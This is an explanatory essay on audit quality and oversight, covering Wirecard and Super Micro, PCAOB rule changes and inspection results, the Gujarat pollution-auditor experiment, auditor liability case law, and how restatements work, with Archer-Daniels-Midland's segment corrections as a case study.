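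The absence of a restatement also doesn't show that every figure a company gave investors was right. In August 2024, before its audit was finished, Super Micro announced a profit of about $1.21 billion for the year. The audited figure was about $1.15 billion. The change was not a restatement, because the company had not yet filed its annual accounts, but investors had already seen the higher number.

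The two readings are compatible. EY could reasonably have decided that it could not finish the audit, and BDO could reasonably have decided, with more information and more work, that the accounts were fair. In August 2025, after the dispute had ended, Super Micro reported that it still had material weaknesses in internal control.

### New rules on confirmation and fraud

The PCAOB's new version of AS 2310, its standard on confirmation, applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash held by a third party, auditors must now get a confirmation or directly examine records kept by a knowledgeable outsider. The old version called for confirmation of what customers owed but had no similar requirement for cash. The auditor must also control the process, from choosing what to confirm to receiving the reply.

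The PCAOB (2025) has also issued guidance on a new rule about electronic documents that a company receives from outsiders and passes on to its auditor. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor has to understand where such a document came from and how the company handled it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed the document, or test the company's controls over it.

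EY's German audits of Wirecard did not follow PCAOB standards, so applying these changes to the case is only a thought experiment. Under them, the auditor could not have counted scans or bank statements that it received through Wirecard as confirmations, and would have had to check whether anyone at Wirecard had altered them.

It is less clear that the new AS 2310 would have stopped EY from accepting the trustee's letters. EY could have argued that the trustee was the third party holding the cash and had confirmed the balance directly. A critic could reply that the trustee only managed the accounts and the bank had the records, so a careful auditor would have written to the bank. A dishonest bank employee could still have sent a false reply, though addressing the request to the department responsible for confirmations, as KPMG tried to do, would have made that harder.

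The international standard on fraud, ISA 240, has also been revised for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Auditors will have to find out more about a company's whistleblower program, if it has one, and about how management deals with allegations of fraud. In their reports on listed companies, they will also have to describe the fraud-related matters that needed the most attention.

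In the Wirecard audits, EY already had to respond to signs of fraud, and the press had published detailed allegations before EY signed the 2018 accounts. A stricter standard might have led EY to contact the bank sooner, but the existing rules already allowed it to do so. The reporting requirement might have helped investors more. If EY had treated the escrow accounts as a fraud-related matter, it would have had to describe how it checked them, and readers could have learned that it relied on a trustee's letters.

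## Who pays, inspects and sues auditors

Rules on evidence help only if the auditor is willing to press its client for that evidence. The client pays the auditor's fee, and an auditor that presses too hard may lose the work.

### The conflict of interest

As an illustration, suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year in profit from a client it expects to keep for ten years. It finds a material misstatement that management refuses to correct. If the firm objects, it may lose $20 million in future profit. If it signs and the misstatement comes to light, lawsuits, fines and lost business will cost it $100 million. A firm that cared only about money would sign if it thought the chance of exposure was below 20%. Regulators and courts can raise both the chance of exposure and its cost. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor reduces how much the auditor loses by objecting.

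The conflict of interest can be worse for the partner in charge than for the firm. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. That was a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but losing it would have badly hurt the partners who served Enron.

Most disputes between auditors and clients are over estimates, where an auditor can accept the client's figure without feeling dishonest. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that auditors' bias toward clients is largely unconscious, so threats of punishment may do little to prevent it.

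A large audit firm, however, relies on its reputation to sell audits to thousands of clients and would be foolish to risk it for one. Andersen's collapse in 2002 shows how much a firm can lose, but that risk did not stop Andersen from signing Enron's accounts. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud soon lost the client, which suggests that auditors do face pressure to keep quiet.

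### The rules on independence

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which still had companies pay for their own audits but tried to reduce management's influence over the auditor. A listed company's audit committee must hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The committee's members must be independent directors, who may not take consulting fees from the company.

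The act also bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of accounting systems. An auditor that had designed a client's accounting system would be checking its own work, and would also have more income from that client to lose. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves in advance. The lead partner must leave the audit after five years, and senior members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job at the client.

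Management still has some influence over how audit committees judge auditors. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, informal discussions with management played a meaningful role in their assessments. An executive who resents a demanding auditor can therefore lower the committee's opinion of it. The chairs also valued continuity in the audit team, which partner rotation is meant to interrupt.

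Some reformers would make companies change audit firms, not just partners. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of this before the 2002 act, but Congress did not require it. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer. A new firm has less reason to defend the previous firm's judgements, but it starts out knowing less about the company.

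### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the audited company neither chooses nor pays its auditor. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator.

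Under the system's rules, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

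The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
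- In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the technicians also made surprise checks at plants in the ordinary system, which let the researchers compare reported and true pollution under both systems. The table shows the share of boiler-smoke particle readings that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

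| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat checks. Many auditors had evidently made up readings low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good.

Across all the pollutants, the repeat checks found that 56% of readings at ordinary plants were within the limit. Auditors had put the share about 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

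The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, so accurate reports exposed the worst polluters to the greatest risk of severe penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also widened the average difference, and when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

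Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But the researchers did not randomly assign the bonuses, so something else could have caused the jump.

The parts of the reform also probably depend on each other. A plant that can still choose its auditor can shop for a lenient one, even if a central fund pays the fee. If nobody checks the readings, a randomly assigned auditor can invent them and keep the fee. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warned that it might work less well over time, for example if the technicians began colluding with the auditors.

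### What carries over to financial audits

The most useful lesson for financial audits is that the same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed. Duflo and colleagues think all markets for outside audits have the same basic conflict of interest, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Ethics training would probably have done little for auditors who had to compete with sellers of cheap, favorable reports.

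The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to the United States. Gujarat's auditors worked in a system that the regulator, the plants and the auditors all considered unreliable. More than 40% of the readings at ordinary plants actually exceeded the limit, so there was much false reporting to remove. US auditors already have to document their work for inspectors and can face expensive lawsuits, so a reform there would have less to improve.

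A pollution reading is also much easier to check than an audit opinion. A technician can take another sample at the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers. Repeating a bank's audit would cost about as much as the first, and two honest auditors could disagree about how many borrowers will default. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor might encourage the first to guess what the second would conclude.

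Random assignment would be harder too. An auditor needs time to learn a large company's accounts, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. There are also few firms to choose from. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value, and some of them may already be selling a company services that would disqualify them from auditing it. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in such a concentrated market, but add that recent US history suggests reputation is not enough without oversight.

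### How the PCAOB inspects audits

The PCAOB's inspection program is the closest US equivalent to Gujarat's repeat checks. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. It examined parts of 780 audits in 2025 (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

Inspectors do not redo the audit. They pick areas such as revenue or inventory, read the auditor's file and ask whether the evidence was good enough. If it was not, they list the audit in Part I.A of the firm's inspection report. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits that end up there. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

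| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency does not mean the accounts were wrong. If an auditor accepts a $30 million inventory figure without enough checking, the inspectors can criticize the audit even if the figure is right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) gives the audit profession's own view that inspection findings are not meant to be a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

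The rates also do not describe the average audit, because the PCAOB selects most audits for their risk and only some at random. A change in how inspectors select audits can therefore look like a change in quality. As an illustration, suppose a firm performs 1,000 audits, 100 of them risky, and inspectors would find deficiencies in 30% of the risky audits and 3% of the others, or 5.7% overall. If they inspect 60 risky audits and 4 others, they will find a deficiency rate of about 28%. If they inspect 40 risky audits and 24 others the next year, the rate will fall to about 20%, although the firm's work is no better.

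In October 2026, the PCAOB's staff published wider results for 2025. Jha reports that the rate for all inspected firms fell from 38% to 23%. Among US firms outside the global networks, it fell from 52% to 18% for those inspected every year and from 53% to 32% for the smaller ones. At foreign firms in the global networks, it rose from 24% to 26%.

Regulators elsewhere did not see such a sharp fall in 2025. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), had significant findings in 23% of the files it inspected in 2025, down from 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR, 2026) surveys its members every year about their inspections of firms in the six largest global networks. In its 2025 survey, the share of listed-company audits with at least one finding was slightly higher than in 2024, continuing what IFIAR called a "troubling trend", according to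 Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Countries differ in how they choose audits and what they count as a finding, so trends are safer to compare than levels.

### Better audits or softer inspections?

The Big Four's rate fell during a shake-up at the PCAOB. Its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025, and George Botic, another board member, became acting chair. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, later cut its budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Demetrios Logothetis became chair in February 2026.

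*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that audits are unlikely to have improved so much in one year. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 17%, not 8%. The post puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000, a figure that an AI model calculated and the author checked. The calculation can't show whether the fall came from better audits, different choices of what to inspect or more lenient inspectors.

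The author specifically suspects that the board removed findings after the inspectors had finished. A firm sees a draft of its inspection report and has 30 days to contest it. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version. In 2025 the Big Four's reports all had the same date. In 2026 the reports for KPMG and Deloitte were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The different dates would make sense if some firms had contested their findings. The author concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. A firm may also contest a finding because the finding is wrong.

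The timing gives the firms a partial defence. In September 2025, months before Logothetis arrived, Botic told an investor group that early results showed fewer deficiencies, and he credited the firms' efforts (Bloomberg Tax, *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025). So the new board cannot have caused the whole fall, though it could have added to it when it approved the final reports. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

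The 8% rate also looks less extraordinary beside earlier years than beside the last three. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the Big Four's rate as 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022. But this history can also support the skeptics. The rate rose ten points in the year Williams took over, and it seems unlikely that audits suddenly became that much worse. The rise may instead reflect a stricter board, in which case a more lenient board could lower the rate.

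Favoritism toward powerful firms does not easily explain the results at other firms. The rate fell even more at the annually inspected US firms outside the global networks, which have less political influence. PCAOB inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This shows that the regulator was still willing to publish bad results, but it does not rule out lenient treatment of particular firms.

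Some of the improvement is probably real, because it began in 2024 under Williams and Canadian inspectors saw a similar fall that year. It is much less clear how much of the further drop from 20% to 8% reflects better audits. After publishing the October report, Logothetis said the PCAOB was still working to identify the causes. Audit committees could learn more by asking their auditors which draft findings the PCAOB removed and why, since auditors are allowed to tell them.

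Later inspection results may be hard to compare with these. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments when choosing risky audits. A firm may well know best which of its audits are weak, and he said the change could let the PCAOB inspect more of them. But the firm would then help choose the sample on which the public judges it.

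### The fall in enforcement

The PCAOB can also fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports that the PCAOB and the SEC brought 39 new cases against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million. The SEC brought two of the cases, its fewest in any year since 2018.

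In 2025, the PCAOB completed 28 cases about the performance of audits before Williams left (about four a month) and five afterwards (about one a month), according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

The slowdown in enforcement is better evidence than the inspection results that the regulator has changed. Enforcement cases usually concern audits from several years earlier, so better audits in 2025 could not explain a sudden drop that summer. An outgoing chair may have hurried to finish cases, which would make the drop look larger. But if auditors expect fewer penalties, they have less reason to refuse to sign bad accounts, and lawsuits become more important as a deterrent.

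### Who can sue an auditor

A company can sue its own auditor for careless work because the two have a contract. But if senior managers committed fraud, New York courts may treat the fraud as the company's own wrongdoing and reject the claim. Investors and lenders usually have no contract with the auditor, and courts have worried about how many of them an auditor might have to compensate.

The classic American case is *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven audited a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Company, and gave the company 32 signed copies of the audit report to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of over $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares relied on the report to lend the company money and lost heavily when it failed.

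New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could not sue for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless mistake could expose auditors to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, because an auditor commits fraud by giving an opinion it does not genuinely believe. Very careless work can be evidence of that lack of belief. Many US states have since loosened the negligence rule and now let a lender sue if the auditor knew that the client wanted the report to get that loan.

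In Britain, the House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. It claimed that the audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The Lords ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more shares. In their view, the law requires an audit so that shareholders as a body can oversee the directors, not to help individuals decide what to buy.

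This answer is awkward for investors, who use audited accounts to choose shares. The argument for it is that an auditor charges one client a fee based on the work involved and cannot know how many people will invest, or how much. If auditors had to cover all investors' losses, fees might rise sharply and some companies might struggle to find an auditor. The argument against it is that the people who suffer most from a bad audit often have no claim, while the company, which does, may be run by the people who misled the auditor.

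US securities law gives investors broader rights to sue auditors than *Ultramares* does. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares issued under a registration statement can sue the auditor over the audited accounts in it, without proving that the auditor was dishonest. The auditor can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts were right. SEC rules exclude quarterly and half-year figures that an accountant has only reviewed from this liability. In Anthropic's prospectus, for example, the auditor would be answerable under Section 11 for the audited annual figures but not for unaudited half-year ones.

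Investors who buy in ordinary trading mostly rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to sue auditors. They have to prove that the auditor made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly rather than just carelessly, and that this caused their loss.

### When an opinion can be false

An auditor's conclusion is an opinion, so investors also have to show how an opinion can be false. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies.

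The Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability under Section 11 if the speaker does not believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Readers would reasonably assume that the company had done something to find out.

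This protects an auditor who tested a bank's loans properly and made a reasonable judgement that proved wrong, but it gives much less protection to one who never looked at the loans. A reader of a clean opinion assumes that an audit took place, and the auditor states in the report that it followed PCAOB standards.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled twice on whether that statement matters to investors, in *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. DeCarlo*. The pension funds had invested in AmTrust, an insurer that later restated its accounts, and they sued its auditor, BDO, under Section 10(b). They alleged that BDO had signed its report on the 2013 accounts before finishing the audit. The SEC had already sanctioned three BDO auditors in 2018 over that audit.

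In August 2023 the court dismissed the claim against BDO because it considered the statement about standards too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. The SEC supported a rehearing, and in December 2024 the court withdrew that opinion and held that the statement could be material, because investors would have seen a warning sign if BDO had been unable to make it.

The second ruling fits the Supreme Court's test of materiality better than the first, since news that the auditor had not finished its audit would surely change the total mix of information. If the auditor's statement did not matter, a company could satisfy investors with any accountant's signature, whether or not the accountant had done the work. The first ruling had some logic, because the same statement appears in every clean report and so cannot help an investor choose between two companies.

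The second ruling only allowed the funds' claim to continue. The funds still had to prove what BDO's auditors knew and that the false statement caused their loss. An investor who buys shares after a poor audit of correct accounts has usually lost nothing. A deficiency in a PCAOB inspection report is therefore far from enough to win a lawsuit. Investors also have difficulty using these reports because the public versions do not name the companies whose audits the inspectors criticized.

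## What restatements show about earlier opinions

Investors learn a company's name when it restates its accounts, which means correcting an error in financial statements it has already published. If the error was material, the auditor's clean opinion on those statements was mistaken. The auditor may still have been careful, and it is often hard to tell.

### Errors, estimates and changes of rule

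Under US GAAP, an error is a mathematical mistake, a misapplied accounting rule, or an oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the company prepared its accounts. Companies also change past figures for reasons other than error.

Suppose a company buys a machine for $10 million, expects it to last ten years and charges $1 million a year against profit. After four years a better model comes out, and the company decides to replace the machine at the end of year six. It charges the remaining $6 million over the next two years. This is a change of estimate, and the first four years' figures stand because nobody could have known about the new model. But if the company had signed a contract at the start to scrap the machine after six years, and its accountants had overlooked it, the figures would have been wrong from the first year.

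A company may also switch from one permitted accounting method to another, such as for valuing inventory. It normally recalculates earlier years so that readers can compare them, even though the old figures followed the rules. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), known as SAB 108, classifies a switch from a method that GAAP does not allow to one that it does as the correction of an error.

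Whether a change to the accounts corrects an error or updates an estimate often depends on what management knew when it prepared the original accounts. A bank that raises its estimate of bad loans in March may have just received bad news, or may have ignored the same news in December. Management has a reason to call the change a new estimate, because it then doesn't have to restate the old accounts. Counts of restatements therefore probably miss some errors.

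### Errors that build up over several years

A company that finds an error has to decide whether it is material, considering both the size of the error and the factors in SAB 99. The size can be unclear if the error recurred over several years.

As an illustration, suppose a company fails to record $1 million of holiday pay that its employees earn each year and have not yet taken. It overstates each year's profit by $1 million (ignoring tax), and after five years it owes employees $5 million more than its balance sheet shows. The company normally treats errors above $4 million as material. Accountants had two ways to measure such an error:

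| Test | What it measures | Error in year five |
|---|---|---|
| Rollover | The part of the error that arose in this year's profit | $1 million |
| Iron curtain | The correction needed to put the year-end balance sheet right | $5 million |

A company that used only the rollover test could leave the error uncorrected each year as the error grew. The SEC's staff knew of companies that had let errors build up this way until removing them would have materially distorted a year's profit. Those companies then argued that the errors should stay on the balance sheet forever.

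The iron curtain test has the opposite weakness. If the company records all $5 million of holiday pay in year five, its year-end balance sheet is right and the test finds no error. But only $1 million of that cost belongs to year five, so the year's profit is $4 million too low.

SAB 108 tells companies to use both tests and to correct the accounts if either shows a material error, as the iron curtain test does here. The company can record the whole $5 million in year five unless understating that year's profit by $4 million would matter to investors, for example by turning a rise in profit into a fall. In that case, it has to correct the figures for the earlier years instead.

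### Reissuance and revision

In the holiday pay example, the company would correct the earlier figures when it next published them as comparisons in its new annual report. Accountants call this a revision, or "little r" restatement. The company doesn't have to amend its old reports, because the error was not material to any of them. If it found that one earlier year's statements were materially wrong, it would have to reissue them with corrections and tell investors to stop relying on the originals. This is a reissuance, or "Big R" restatement.

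Revisions are much more common than reissuances. The Center for Audit Quality counted 4,441 revisions and 1,352 reissuances between 2013 and 2022, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

Companies have reasons to prefer a revision to a reissuance, which requires a public warning and often leads investors to sell. Intelligize's *Companies Less Likely to Do "Big R" Financial Restatements*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, puts the number of reissuances at nearly 1,000 in 2005 and about 120 in 2018. Total restatements also fell over that period, which suggests that reporting improved. But some revisions were not obviously minor. The pizza chain Papa John's changed some of its 2016 and 2017 figures by more than 5% without reissuing its accounts.

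Intelligize also cites a study of more than 2,700 errors between 2009 and 2015 that companies had corrected without a reissuance. The SEC questioned 116 of them, about 4%, and only one became a reissuance. Either the companies had mostly classified their errors correctly, or the SEC rarely challenged the classification. Because the SEC questioned so few, the low number of reversals is weak evidence that the rest were immaterial.

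Investors can care about errors that auditors have waived as immaterial. When SAB 108 took effect, companies could correct some old errors without restating earlier years if they disclosed them. *Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* found that investors reacted negatively to these disclosures. The reaction was linked to whether the current auditor had waived the error and to how important the client was to the auditor. Investors may therefore have been reacting to what the waiver suggested about the auditor's independence as well as to the amounts.

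### After a company finds a material error

#### The warning to investors

Once a company concludes that investors should no longer rely on its published financial statements, it has four business days to file a Form 8-K under Item 4.02. It has to identify the statements, describe the error as far as it can, and disclose whether it has discussed the matter with its auditor. It must also file if its auditor concludes that the audit report is no longer reliable. The corrected figures may come weeks or months later. Item 4.02 covers only financial statements, so an AI developer that corrects a published test result does not have to file under it.

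#### The auditor's duties

An auditor has no duty to keep checking accounts after the date of its report unless the company is about to sell securities using them, according to the PCAOB's *AS 2905*. But if the auditor learns of something it would have investigated during the audit, it must find out whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of the report. A contract forged before that date would meet the second condition, but a fire that destroys a warehouse a month later would not.

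The auditor then considers whether the facts would have changed its report, and whether people who still rely on the accounts would think those facts important. If both are true, it advises the company to tell those people. The company can issue corrected accounts straight away if it knows the effect of the error, or include the correction in its next accounts if they are almost ready. If the company needs a long investigation, it should warn readers not to rely on the old accounts in the meantime.

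If the company refuses, the auditor must inform every director. Unless its lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor should then tell the company to stop using the audit report, and tell regulators and anyone it knows is relying on the report to stop relying on it. An auditor usually doesn't know who a listed company's shareholders are, so in practice it asks the SEC to pass on the warning.

The auditor can do this even if the company has blocked its investigation. In that case, it may disclose only that it has received information the company would not help it check, and only if it believes the accounts are likely to be misleading. It should not comment on anyone's motives.

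#### Corrected accounts and executives' pay

The company files an amended annual report with a new audit opinion. The auditor often puts two dates on this opinion, the original and a later one that applies only to the correction, because it has not rechecked the rest. The company also has to reconsider whether its internal controls were effective, since they failed to catch the error.

Under SEC Rule 10D-1, a listed company must then check whether the error increased its executives' pay. If an executive received a $500,000 bonus based on profit, and would have received $400,000 on the corrected figure, the company must recover $100,000. The rule covers the three years before the restatement and applies even to executives who did nothing wrong. It covers revisions as well as reissuances, so a company has less to gain by calling an error immaterial.

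Few companies have recovered any pay so far. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026), 235 companies ticked a box on their annual reports in 2025 to show they had corrected an error, and 90 indicated they had to analyze executives' pay. Only eight invoked their recovery policies, up from two in 2024. Many errors may not have affected the figures that determined bonuses.

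### Archer-Daniels-Midland's internal sales

In 2024 Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), an American grain trader and food processor, corrected figures for its business segments twice, first as a revision and then as a reissuance.

ADM's three segments buy from and sell to each other. These sales cancel out in the company's consolidated accounts, but their prices affect how much profit each segment reports. Suppose the grain segment spends $80 on soybeans and sells them to the Nutrition segment for $100. Nutrition turns them into an ingredient that it sells for $130, with no other costs. The grain segment makes $20 and Nutrition makes $30. If the internal price falls to $90, the grain segment makes $10 and Nutrition makes $40, but ADM's total profit is still $50.

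Nutrition was the smallest segment, but ADM promoted it to investors as an important source of growth. From January 2020 to July 2022, it repeatedly told them that Nutrition's operating profit could grow 15% to 20% a year. In the notes to its accounts, ADM said that it recorded sales between segments at close to market prices.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026) describes how executives adjusted internal sales when ADM's Nutrition segment was about to miss its targets. In 2021, for example, the grain segment gave Nutrition a rebate on an ingredient called white flake, although the original sales contracts did not provide for one. One executive disliked the word "rebate" because it sounded like a gift, and another suggested "risk sharing". Bonuses for ADM's managers, including managers in the segments that gave up profit, depended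 partly on Nutrition's profit.

The table compares the adjustments with ADM's consolidated pre-tax profit and with Nutrition's growth.

| Year | Profit shifted to Nutrition | Share of ADM's pre-tax profit | Nutrition's growth as reported | Growth without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $20.7 million | 0.6% | 20% | 17% |
| 2022 | $9.1 million | 0.2% | 7% | 5% |

ADM agreed to pay a $40 million penalty in January 2026 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

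#### Two corrections in one year

On 21 January 2024, ADM announced that it was investigating accounting in its Nutrition segment, put its chief financial officer on leave and withdrew its forecast for the segment. Its shares fell 24% on the next trading day in response to all three announcements.

ADM corrected three years of internal sales in its 2023 annual report, published on 12 March. Bloomberg Law's *Bigger Problems for ADM Lurk Within Small Accounting Error Fix* (2024) explains that ADM treated this as a revision, so it neither filed a special warning nor reissued its old reports. ADM did report a material weakness in its controls. Bloomberg Law's *ADM Rises After Revising Years of Internal Unit Sales* (2024) reports that the shares rose that day because some investors had feared worse.

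Later that year, ADM tested its new controls and found more errors. It had wrongly reported some sales within a segment, and some other transactions, as sales between segments. On 4 November, after discussions with the SEC's staff, the board decided to restate the segment figures for 2021 to 2023 and the first half of 2024. In its *Form 8-K* (2024), filed under Item 4.02, ADM warned investors not to rely on the earlier filings. It also canceled its call with analysts 14 hours before the start, according to Bloomberg's *ADM to Amend Results, Cancels Call on More Accounting Errors* (2024).

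ADM's amended annual report, *Form 10-K/A*, left all the main consolidated statements unchanged. Revenue for 2023 was still $93.9 billion, net profit $3.5 billion and total assets $54.6 billion. ADM corrected its segment note and the quarterly segment figures. Restated internal sales for 2023 were $3.1 billion, and Nutrition's restated operating profit was $427 million, about 7% of the total for the three segments.

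ADM's auditor, EY, gave the restated accounts a clean opinion, dated 12 March 2024 except for the restatement, which was dated 18 November 2024, but gave an adverse opinion on ADM's internal controls. EY noted that the weakness in those controls also affected ADM's checks on the figures it used to test goodwill, the amount a company pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. If a segment looks more profitable than it is, a company may write down its goodwill too late, which would overstate consolidated profit, but ADM reported no such effect.

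#### Was the error material?

S&P Global Ratings' *Archer Daniels Midland Co.'s Announced Restatements Remain Immaterial* (2024) judged the restatements by ADM's consolidated performance, which makes sense for a rating agency because lenders depend on the whole company's ability to repay them. Shareholders had more reason to care about the segments, because ADM had told them that its Nutrition segment would drive its growth. The SEC staff's guidance in SAB 99 treats that kind of emphasis on a segment as a reason why a small error in it may be material.

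The two labels don't reliably indicate how serious the misconduct was. ADM first corrected the artificial prices in March, as a revision. Before the reissuance, it found more errors, mostly about which sales to count as internal. The reissued accounts covered both groups of errors. Outsiders can't tell whether the SEC staff's questions or the new errors did more to change ADM's decision.

The case also shows how an auditor can miss an error that matters. EY's opinions covered the notes, including the false statement about market prices. But 5% of ADM's pre-tax profit for 2021 was about $166 million, eight times the white flake rebate. An auditor using a threshold of that size for every account would have been unlikely to examine the rebate. Outsiders can't tell whether EY set a lower threshold for segment profits, which investors followed closely.

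### How often companies restate

Companies that file with the SEC made 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 in 2024, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*. The 2025 total was the second-lowest in 20 years. The most common problems were whether to classify an item as debt or equity (27% of restatements) and when to record revenue (14%). Restatements by foreign companies rose to 52, the most since 2007.

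The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) covers only reissuances, which about 3% of companies announced each year between 2005 and 2024. On average, 29% of these companies had changed auditors in the year before the announcement, compared with 11% of companies in general that changed auditors each year.

At these average rates, about 300 of 10,000 companies would reissue their accounts in a year, and 87 of those would have changed auditors. Overall, about 1,100 of the 10,000 would have changed auditors. The chance of a reissuance is therefore roughly 8% after a change of auditor and roughly 2.4% otherwise. A change of auditor is a warning sign for investors, but most companies that change auditors do not reissue their accounts.

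The link between auditor changes and restatements has several possible explanations. A new auditor may question a treatment that the old one accepted for years. An auditor may also resign because it distrusts management, or a company may dismiss an auditor that has started to object. In the last two cases, the same problem causes both the change and the restatement.

Sometimes the earlier auditor was at fault. In May 2024 the SEC sanctioned BF Borgers, an audit firm with many small listed clients. When the clients' new auditors re-audited the old accounts, they found errors. Over four years, companies made more than 200 restatements of annual reports that BF Borgers or another firm, Marcum, had audited, according to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*. In 72% of these cases, the company had to reissue its accounts.

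### Restatements and the quality of audits

Even a material restatement does not prove that the auditor was negligent. A careful auditor can still miss a well-hidden fraud. An auditor may also accept a reasonable reading of a difficult rule, and regulators may later reject that reading.

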